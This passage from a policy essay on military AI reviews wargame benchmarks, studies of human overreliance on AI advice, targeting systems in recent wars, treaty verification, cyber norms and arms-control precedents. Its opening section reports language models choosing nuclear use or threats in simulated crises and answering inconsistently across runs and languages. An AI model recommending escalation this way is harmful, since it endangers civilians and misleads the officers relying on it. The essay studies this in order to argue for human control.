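*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested the same worry as Payne's games, but on a far larger scale and without a score to win. Eight models gave about 380,000 answers to multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios by international relations experts. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers. Threats were much more common, at 8–22% depending on the model.

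The two results are closer than they look, because Jensen and colleagues counted single decisions and Payne counted whole games. An average game of Payne's contained about 30 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 45% of games would include it. The rules and the way the players responded to each other may account for much of the remaining difference.

Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times. In the escalation scenarios, a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the questions, and on 24% it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models threatened or used nuclear force in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10% when they advised the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' actual policies. Without human answers to the same questions, it is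 unclear whether experts would have been more consistent.

The language of the prompt can also affect whether a model escalates. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models whether to destroy an opponent that could not retaliate, with 30 runs for each combination of model, scenario and language. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93% of runs in every language. The high launch rates are not surprising, because launching always guaranteed victory and the instructions told the model that its leaders expected to win. But these rules were the same in every language, so they cannot explain the difference between Claude's English and Japanese results.

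### What a simulated leader can show

These experiments are a good way to find out how a model's advice could mislead. An army that plans to use a model should know that the model's answer may change with the language, the deadline or chance. It can test for this with little effort by running thousands of simulated crises, which it could never do with real ministers.

The experiments are much weaker evidence of what a president would do, because a simulated leader has no family in the capital, no general who might refuse an order and no ally on the telephone. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. He also considers whether people are less restrained than their record suggests, since the world has had only 80 years of nuclear crises and may have been lucky.

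The wargames also leave out the most likely arrangement, in which a model advises and a person decides. If a model wrongly recommends a strike in one crisis out of ten, the harm depends on how often officers recognise the bad advice.

### Who trusts AI advice too much

Horowitz and Kahn tested this on 9,000 adults in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. They completed five practice rounds, then ten timed rounds. In most of the timed rounds, participants gave an initial answer, received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

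People who knew least about AI had a 20% chance of switching their answer after receiving advice from an AI. The chance rose to 25% for people with a little more knowledge and experience, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the rise to overconfidence among beginners, who know enough to be impressed by AI but not enough to doubt it. People who had done badly during practice switched more often. Switching was also more common in the harder rounds, where the pictures were more obscured and people sometimes had less time, but only by about 3.5 percentage points.

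Switching answers is an imperfect measure of misplaced trust, because a person who switches to the right answer has used the advice well. Kahn and colleagues therefore separated right advice from wrong. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. They looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

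The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the rounds with AI advice, and the public in 9.0%. About half of that advice was right, so these figures understate how often people followed the AI when it was wrong. When the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task. Military training may therefore help, though the cadets took the test three years after the public, when AI was more familiar. Both groups failed to switch to correct advice in about 45% of rounds, so the cadets' training did not make them more willing to accept it, although some participants may just have been confident in their first answer.

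In both experiments, participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's recommendation, a safeguard that a real command post may lack. An officer who sees the AI's answer first has no independent judgement to compare it with, and may accept bad advice more often than the cadets did. The task also involved no enemy, exhaustion or deaths.

### The record in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

Armies now use decision-support systems in large wars. Kahn and colleagues list Ukraine's Delta, GisArta and Kropyva, which combine battlefield reports and recommend actions. They also list Israel's Gospel and Lavender, which recommended targets in Gaza. The US military has confirmed using "a variety of advanced AI tools" against Iran, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026).

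The gain in speed is well documented. Before the Iran war, 20 people in an American army corps, using the Maven Smart System, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours, with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month.

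It is less clear how carefully people checked those targets. If 20 people on 12-hour shifts had reviewed 1,000 targets in a day, they could have spent about 14 person-minutes on each. But the pace alone does not prove that anyone rushed, because the armed forces may have used many more reviewers, and planners may have prepared many of the targets weeks in advance.

Early reports from Gaza said that Israeli operators had only seconds to decide on each target that Lavender produced. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably inaccurate, and that the results depended on how much uncertainty commanders were willing to accept. If they are right, the same software could be fairly cautious or very deadly, depending on the threshold an officer sets.

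The worst known case from the Iran war is the strike on a school in Minab on 28 February 2026, the war's first day. It killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation based on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The officials named excessive reliance on AI as a cause, along with outdated satellite images, flawed intelligence and staffing cuts, which the headline omits. The United States has not officially accepted responsibility, so the role of AI has been reported but has not been established. Nobody outside the review can say whether a slower process would have caught the mistake.

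None of this shows that AI caused an escalation. Kahn and colleagues mention systems from all three wars without attributing an escalation to any of them, although their survey is brief and did not look for such cases. Trump ordered the attack on Iran. The killing of Iran's supreme leader on the first day was an extreme escalation, but it looks like a political choice that AI helped to carry out. Faster targeting may still have made the war more attractive. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that "leaders have conflated speed/scale with military victory", which would make them more willing to start wars they cannot finish.

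### How AI could steady a crisis

Better information can prevent a war from starting by mistake. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm, but a more nervous officer might have passed it on as real. AI could help by comparing the alarm with other evidence. Suppose Arden's satellite software and its radar software each raise a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will do so on the same day about once in 2,700 years. But if both were trained on the same simulated attacks, they may make the same mistake at the same time, and the second alarm would give Arden's leaders false confidence in the first.

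Faster analysis can also give leaders more time to think. If missiles will land in 15 minutes and analysis takes 10, leaders have five minutes to decide. If AI cuts the analysis to two minutes, they have 13. They benefit only if they use the extra time to check the warning rather than respond sooner.

Supporters of military AI also expect it to spare civilians, which could reduce the pressure for revenge. A system could compare an old target list with new satellite images and flag a building whose use has changed. After the school strike in Minab, US Central Command tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to check intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. This is a sensible use because a warning can save a school, even if false ones waste a few minutes.

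There is little evidence so far that AI has reduced civilian harm in practice. Shabibi (2026) examined early American use of Maven in Somalia in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the casualty-monitoring group Airwars. Civilian harm rose after AI was introduced, and Shabibi found no evidence that AI had reduced it. The rise does not prove that AI was to blame, since other things about the campaign may also have changed, but anyone who claims that AI makes war more humane should be able to point to a campaign in which it did.

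### Which rules the evidence favours

The case for human control is clearest for the decision to use nuclear weapons. Models that choose nuclear use in one run and a peaceful option in the next are unfit to make that decision, and nobody could correct a mistake. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have promised human control in some form, and the United States and China affirmed it together in 2024. Payne cites research suggesting that automation can make a nuclear threat more believable because it leaves leaders less room to back down. That helps deterrence, but automation also removes the person who might recognise a false alarm.

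Promises about the launch itself do not cover early-warning software, so governments should also require a separate kind of sensor, with software trained on different data, to confirm any warning. They should show leaders the evidence as well as the conclusion. If they use a language model at all, they should ask it the same question many times and report how often the answers disagree.

The evidence also favours, less strongly, protecting time for review. No experiment has isolated the effect of haste on officers who use AI. But people relied on advice slightly more in harder and faster rounds, and the cadets rejected most wrong advice when they had the means to check it. An army could require reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the AI's, display the age of every piece of intelligence, and limit how many targets one person approves in an hour. These rules would slow decisions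 somewhat. A commander might have to shorten the review during a surprise attack, but there is usually time for a full review of a list of fixed buildings.

The case for limiting automated retaliation rests more on reasoning than on evidence, because no public record describes two automated armies fighting by themselves. Warships already use automatic guns against incoming missiles because a sailor could not react in time, and banning those guns would lead to deaths. Returning fire at the launcher, however, extends the fight to the other side's territory or ships. Brevia could let its systems shoot down missiles and drones automatically but require an officer to order any strike on the launcher. The launcher might escape before the officer gives the order. That would be a small loss if the first shot was a malfunction but a larger one if it was the start of an invasion, so an officer should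 always be on duty to give the order quickly.

The evidence shows that AI can make particular mistakes more likely, but not that military AI makes escalation more likely overall. These rules impose a small burden compared with the harm of the wars they might prevent.

### What would decide the matter

The most useful experiment would put serving officers through the same crisis with and without AI advice. Researchers could vary the deadline at random, to separate its effect from the scenario's, and use rules that allow teams to win through restraint. If teams with AI advice escalated more often even when they had plenty of time, the advice would be at fault. If they escalated more only under short deadlines, armies should protect the time for review before they worry about the model. To test opposing systems, two allied armies could run their models and drones against each other in simulation,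 since rivals would be unlikely to agree to this.

Evidence from real operations would have to include decisions that went well. Armies could record when an AI recommendation arrived, what the officer thought beforehand, how long the review took and what happened next, and compare those records with similar decisions made without AI. Independent investigators could examine near misses in the same way. The Pentagon could begin by publishing a redacted version of its review of the Minab strike, including how long anyone looked at the school before the attack.

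## Do states keep rules that are hard to check?

If Brevia's army waits for an officer's order before it fires back and Arden's does not, Brevia may lose the opening hours of a war. Neither government can see inside the other's software to check whether it keeps such a rule. Game theory suggests that whether states keep rules like this depends on how much governments care about the future, how often they catch cheats and what they do about it, though sceptics conclude that rules on AI restrain only honest states.

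### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

Suppose Arden and Brevia promise not to plant attack software in each other's power grids. The table shows what each gains in a year, with Arden's gain first.

| | Brevia complies | Brevia cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Arden complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Arden cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Arden does better by cheating, whatever Brevia does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if Brevia complies, and 1 instead of 0 if Brevia cheats. Brevia faces the same choice, so both cheat and get 1, although each would get 3 if both complied. This is the prisoner's dilemma that the Dutch defence minister invoked when many governments declined to endorse principles on military AI.

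But rivals usually deal with each other for many years. Let *T* be the gain from cheating on a state that complies (5 in the table), *R* the gain from mutual restraint (3), and *P* the gain when both cheat (1). Let *d* be the weight a government puts on next year compared with this year, and *q* the chance each year that the other side detects cheating. If the other side detects it, restraint ends for good.

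Complying every year is worth *R*/(1−*d*), or 30 if *d* is 0.9. A government that cheats for one year gets *T* immediately. After that, it faces permanent mutual cheating with probability *q* and continued restraint otherwise. Restraint pays if

*R*/(1−*d*) ≥ *T* + *d* × [*q* × *P*/(1−*d*) + (1−*q*) × *R*/(1−*d*)]

which simplifies to

*q* ≥ (1−*d*)(*T*−*R*) / (*d*(*R*−*P*))

With the numbers in the table, the threshold is 11% if *d* is 0.9 and 67% if *d* is 0.6. The threshold is the same for a government that plans to cheat every year until someone notices. So even poor detection can sustain a rule between governments that expect to deal with each other for decades. If *d* is below 0.5, even certain detection is not enough. AI could also raise the threshold by making cheating more rewarding. If *T* rises from 5 to 9, a government with a *d* of 0.9 needs to face a 33% chance of detection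 instead of 11%.

### What the model leaves out

Brevia may accuse Arden by mistake. If false alarms end restraint in 5% of the years in which both sides comply, the agreement is worth less to both, and the threshold for a patient government rises from 11% to 21%. Forgiving a first offence would protect the agreement from false alarms, but it would reduce the penalty for cheating.

A government also contains agencies with different aims. *Two (or Too Many) Cheers for UN Cyber Diplomacy?* (Devanny, 2025) quotes the security researcher Dave Aitel's remark that "every government disagrees internally" about limits on cyber operations. Arden's diplomats may sincerely promise restraint while its intelligence service continues the same operations.

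The model assumes the two sides have already agreed on what restraint means. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that rivals also compete over whose terms prevail, so each may hold out for a better deal even when any deal would help both. The model also assumes the game continues. A government that expects a lead in AI to give it lasting dominance has little reason to fear what its rival will do in ten years.

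### Why software is harder to inspect than missiles

Inspection could solve much of the problem if states allowed it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states often refuse because inspectors learn too much. An agreement needs enough openness to expose cheating, but not so much that it helps the other side win a war. After the 1991 Gulf War, for example, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use the findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein.

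*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examined 24 military technologies and found that two features affected how hard this balance was to strike. One is whether outsiders can tell the military version of a technology from the civilian one. The other is how widely armies and businesses use the technology, since inspecting a widely used one exposes many unrelated secrets.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
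|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles: several agreements | Warships: limits that states checked mainly through their own intelligence |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: inspections of civilian plants | Satellites, modern drones and cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and the Soviets wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans refused, and they did not want Soviet inspectors near their satellites. In June 1979, during these talks, the two governments signed an agreement on long-range missiles, which were much easier to recognise than anti-satellite weapons.

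Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to belong with satellites and cyber weapons. A drone that needs an operator's command to attack can look exactly like one that doesn't. Even if Brevia let Arden's inspectors read its control software, Brevia could upload a different version after they left. The inspectors might also learn which camouflage confuses the drone's image model, and Arden could use that in a war. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* adds that nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements, but experts have no comparable way to determine what a neural network will do.

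Vaynman and Volpe suggest that rules for technologies like these should cover what states do instead of what they possess. But nobody can detect a violation of such a rule until after it has done harm.

### What verification could catch

The most developed proposal for autonomous weapons follows this approach. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) describes the scheme, which Altmann and Mark Gubrud first proposed in 2013. When an operator attacks with a remotely controlled drone, the control station records what the operator saw, the commands, and the operator's hands on the controls. The drone separately records when it fired. Software turns each record into a hash, a digital fingerprint that does not reveal the contents. An international organisation collects the hashes. Months later, when the recordings are no longer useful to the enemy, the organisation asks for some of the originals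 and checks that they produce the same hashes.

These logs would show if an army edited its recordings afterwards or if its drones fired without a command. ICRAC (2018), a committee of experts that wants limits on military robots, supports such records because it considers advance checks of the software "virtually impossible". But the logs would not cover drones that an army never registered, and they cannot show whether an operator used judgement or approved a strike by reflex. If one operator approved 40 targets in 40 minutes, the log would show the pace, but the treaty would need a standard for deciding whether that was too fast. A treaty that allowed some autonomy, such as a radar-hunting drone confined to a set area for two hours, would also need logs of the limits an officer set before launch.

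Wreckage could reveal some unregistered weapons. According to *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025), a drone that cannot receive commands probably attacked by itself, and one without a specialised AI chip probably did not. An AI chip alone is weak evidence of an autonomous attack, because it may only have guided the drone to a target that a person chose. Investigators could also look for drones that react faster than people can, or that attack in larger numbers than operators could control. However, military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves.

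Sharing test evidence would reveal less about a weapon than sharing its source code. *Trust by Design?* (Marijan, 2025) proposes an international registry to which states would report their military AI systems, safety measures, accidents and near misses, perhaps with a neutral body to assess the reports. This could catch a government that had hardly tested a system or whose reports did not match known accidents, but not one that tested one version and fielded a more dangerous one. Inspectors could compare hashes of the tested software and the software on a deployed drone, but the comparison would be valid only until the next update.

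Procedures are easier to observe than code. Marijan wants armies to assess each system's effect on human judgement, including operators' workload and their authority to stop an attack. Foreign observers at an exercise could then check whether practice matched the assessment. They would notice if Brevia flew 200 armed drones with four operators, but they could not know whether a commander would abandon the procedure once a war began.

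Computing hardware is the most promising thing to monitor, because large data centres are hard to hide. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every AI training run above a certain size. Data-centre operators would keep tamper-evident records of how they used their chips, and a joint secretariat would check these against chip inventories. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying an AI treaty would be no worse than those that nuclear arms control overcame. Some of the ideal technology does not exist yet, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) notes that physical inspections of data centres can often take its place. *Verifying International Agreements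 on AI* (2025) describes six layers of verification, so that the weak points of one method may be covered by others.

These methods could catch a secret attempt to train a leading model. They would miss the small image model in a drone and Arden's agent, which runs an existing model on a few rented servers. The limit would also become less effective over time. If better training techniques halved the computing power needed for a given model every year, then after three years a training run just under the limit would produce a model that had once needed eight times as much.

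Daley warns that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. Records of chip use may reveal how fast a country could expand its military computing, so governments will withhold data. Withholding it leaves more doubt about cheating, which opponents of the agreement can use to demand still more access. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check for secret nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley observes that neither number came from a technical expert. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required such inspections.

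### The UN cyber norms since 2015

The UN's eleven cyber norms show how states treat promises that nobody formally checks. In December 2015, about six months after a UN expert group that included Russia agreed on the norms, hackers cut power to more than 230,000 people in Ukraine. ThaiCERT's *Sandworm Hackers Target Polish Power Plants Using DynoWiper Malware* (2026) attributes the blackout to Sandworm, a group that Western governments identify as a unit of Russian military intelligence. A second attack blacked out part of Kyiv a year later.

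In June 2017, the same unit hid malware called NotPetya in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, according to the United States and several allies. NotPetya looked like ransomware but destroyed data. It spread far beyond Ukraine, crippled the shipping company Maersk and, by an American estimate, caused more than $10 billion in damage. Russia denied responsibility. If the attribution is right, Russia violated the norm on supply chains as well as the one on critical infrastructure.

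Intrusions into American infrastructure are harder to judge. In February 2024, US agencies reported that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, had been inside some companies' networks for at least five years. Its targets included energy, water and transport companies, and the agencies believed it was preparing to disrupt them in a crisis or war. China denied this. Even if the agencies were right, China could argue that it had damaged nothing, and the norm concerns damage rather than entry. Devanny thinks this kind of preparation was a worse problem by 2025 than when states agreed on the norm.

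On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and freezing weather, hackers attacked more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the national response team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction. Electricity production continued, and security software blocked the malware at the heating plant. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) later disclosed that the hackers had also targeted a second plant that month, getting in through a private mobile network.

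SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that state and non-state actors on both the Russian and Ukrainian sides broke the norms during the war in Ukraine.

These cases show that the norms did not stop some of the attacks they were written to prevent. The norms may still have deterred others, but nobody has counted the attacks that governments considered and rejected. In early 2024, an American official said the norms were serving their purpose (The Record, *Cyber norms serving their purpose despite ongoing attacks, says U.S. official*). However, there is little public evidence of restraint, and in Poland security software rather than restraint protected the heating plant.

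### What naming and sanctions changed

Governments have become more willing to name their attackers. France publicly attributed cyberattacks to Russian military intelligence for the first time in April 2025, and Singapore attributed operations to Chinese actors that July. But investigators can disagree about which group was responsible. After the Polish attacks, the security company ESET blamed Sandworm, while CERT Polska found that the attackers' infrastructure closely matched that of another group, often called Berserk Bear. Britain later sided with CERT Polska and named Centre 16, a unit of Russia's FSB security service, according to Holyrood's *UK sanctions destructive Russian cyber hackers targeting critical services*.

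The Stimson Center's *Attribution and Responsive Action* (2026) reports that practitioners think public attribution matters to victims and voters, but that its effect on attackers is unclear and may be waning. A more hopeful study, *Cyber Diplomacy through Official Public Attribution*, examines attributions from 2000 to 2023 and argues that repeated naming can gradually establish which acts states will not accept. Its main example is Iran's 2022 cyberattack on Albania. A single case can show how such a practice might develop, but not that it changes attackers' behaviour.

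Sanctions have had more visible effects on some attackers than on others. A taskforce of officials and experts convened by RUSI concluded that North Korean hackers still steal cryptocurrency but have much more trouble turning it into usable money. Sanctions have cut some Iranian actors off from Western technology and finance. Russian intelligence officers rarely have money or travel plans in the West, and some have won praise at home for being sanctioned. Criminal gangs are more vulnerable, because partners and service providers may abandon a gang once governments name it.

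Russia can exploit this difference by working through others. Chatham House's *Holding cyber proxies to account* (2026) describes Russia's use of criminals, companies and activists with varying ties to the state, which makes attribution harder and helps Russia evade sanctions. In July 2026 the EU responded with its largest cyber sanctions package so far, which also covered people and organisations that enable such operations (EEAS, *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem*, 2026). It is too early to know whether the package has worked.

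The threat of a larger penalty may have influenced China more. In 2015, while Washington was considering wider economic measures, China and the United States promised not to steal trade secrets to benefit their companies. Lewis writes for RUSI that the pledge collapsed within months. China saw building up its technology by stealing from foreign companies as a matter of national security, and the United States did not object when the theft resumed.

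The repeated game helps explain this record. In the model, a government caught cheating loses 2 points every year for ever. If it loses only a tenth of that, the chance of detection needed to deter a patient government rises from 11% to 111%, so even certain detection would not be enough. Governments often identify the attacker in cyberspace eventually, so better attribution will change little if attackers face no serious consequences.

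### Three weapons that most states gave up

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) lists the bans on chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions among the successes of arms control. Each ban has had violations or departures, and each has a different lesson for AI.

The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical weapons in war but not their possession. Vaynman and Volpe note that use was the easiest part to observe. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 went further by requiring inspections of industry, which companies helped to limit to protect their trade secrets. By July 2023, its inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared. But Syria, which joined in 2013, kept some of its programme secret and used chemical weapons again. Cheating was therefore possible but not easy to hide, as inspectors later identified the Syrian air force as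 responsible for several attacks.

Like AI, chemicals have many civilian uses. The main difference is that most armies had found poison gas unreliable and could do without it, while few people would say the same of AI.

Landmines are closer to autonomous weapons, because a mine explodes without anyone choosing the victim. Under the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, identical hardware can also be legal or illegal depending on how it is used. A Claymore, which fires steel balls in one direction, is legal if a soldier sets it off by remote command and illegal if a tripwire does. Members have accepted that distinction even though inspectors could not tell from a crate of Claymores how an army will use them. They can accept it partly because a tripwire leaves evidence on the ground, which a software setting does not.

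The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter many small bombs, some of which fail to explode on impact and can later kill civilians. Its members have destroyed all the stockpiles they declared. Investigators can usually tell from the remains that the weapon was used, but they may not know which side used it if both have the same type.

### Bans without the largest powers

The United States, Russia and China have joined neither the landmine ban nor the cluster munitions ban. Even so, members of the landmine ban destroyed more than 55 million anti-personnel mines, and legal trade in them almost disappeared. Recorded deaths and injuries from mines and other explosive remnants fell from over 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 in 2013. Clearance and the end of several wars contributed to that fall, and casualties later rose again.

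The bans also had some influence on countries that had not joined them. The United States has hardly used anti-personnel mines since 1991. Its last manufacturer of cluster munitions, Textron, stopped making them in 2016 as foreign orders fell and political opposition grew. But this restraint weakened once a major war began. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions, and the United States supplied Ukraine with them from 2023 and with anti-personnel mines from 2024.

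In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty. All five border Russia, which never joined and has laid mines across much of Ukraine. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions convention that March. These countries left because they no longer wanted to give up a weapon that a dangerous neighbour was using. They had not been caught cheating, and their withdrawals followed the rules.

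Brevia would face the same pressure if it joined a treaty on autonomous weapons and Arden did not. To prevent hasty exits, the landmine treaty requires six months' notice and keeps a member bound until the end of any war it is fighting. Ukraine nevertheless announced in July 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, which the treaty does not allow. Stricter exit rules might keep more members in, but they would discourage some countries from joining. It would probably help more to leave Brevia with useful legal weapons, such as drones that hunt radars or wait for an operator's command.

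The 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, is a more encouraging precedent. It has no inspectors, but the United States, Russia and China all joined, and no army is known to have used such weapons widely. States agreed to the ban before blinding lasers were in general use, and armies could still use other lasers to guide bombs and measure distances. Autonomous weapons are already on the battlefield, so the chance to restrict them before they come into use has at least partly passed.

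### What makes compliance likelier

States are more likely to keep a rule if they lose little by doing so. The best early rules on AI would therefore ban acts that most governments do not want to commit anyway, such as letting software decide on a nuclear launch. States are also more likely to comply if they agree on the danger. The Missile Technology Control Regime, which limits missile exports, is voluntary and has no inspectors. Lewis finds very few breaches of it, and attributes this to shared intelligence and the members' common fear of missiles spreading.

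A clear rule leaves states less room for excuses. "No autonomous weapon may target people" is easier to apply than "use appropriate human judgement", and outsiders can find evidence of a violation in wreckage and witness accounts. Sweijs and Romansky (2024), in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, argue that norms spread when important states can accept them, others can check them and someone can enforce them. These conditions can conflict, because the clearest and most enforceable rules are often the hardest for a powerful state to accept.

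Domestic law can help enforce international norms. Interface's *How the EU implements the UN cyber norms* finds that the EU has put the norms into practice most firmly where legislation creates duties and gives regulators power to enforce them. Such laws work better for requiring protection of a hospital than for limiting an intelligence service, because judges rarely see the service's operations. Penalties between rival states should be large enough to matter but small enough that governments will impose them. A threat to suspend the exchange of test data after a first violation is more believable than a threat to abandon restraint for good.

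States have reached arms control agreements in tense times as well as calm ones, according to an analysis in War on the Rocks. The analysis also finds that people often misunderstand the effects of violations. One violation does not prove that a rule has failed, just as one burglary does not prove that laws against theft are useless.

To find out whether a norm on AI works, researchers should look for changes in behaviour that other causes can't easily explain. The number of governments that endorse it is a poor measure. Sweijs and Romansky warn of "norm signalling", in which a state supports a norm for its reputation without changing its behaviour. A lack of violations is also weak evidence if few states can commit them.

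Suppose governments agree not to let AI agents attack hospitals. If state-backed attacks on hospitals then fall by half while the same groups attack factories as often as before, the norm may well be the reason, provided hospitals have not improved their defences more than factories have. If attacks on both fall by half, better security is a more likely explanation. With autonomous weapons, an army has most to gain by cheating when the enemy is jamming its radios, and randomly chosen engagement logs could show whether operators still controlled attacks at those times.

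Governments' reactions to violations are also evidence. A government that conceals a violation at least expects others to object, while one that openly defends it may be trying to change the rule. It would be stronger evidence if a government prosecuted its own officers or sanctioned an ally for breaking the rule.
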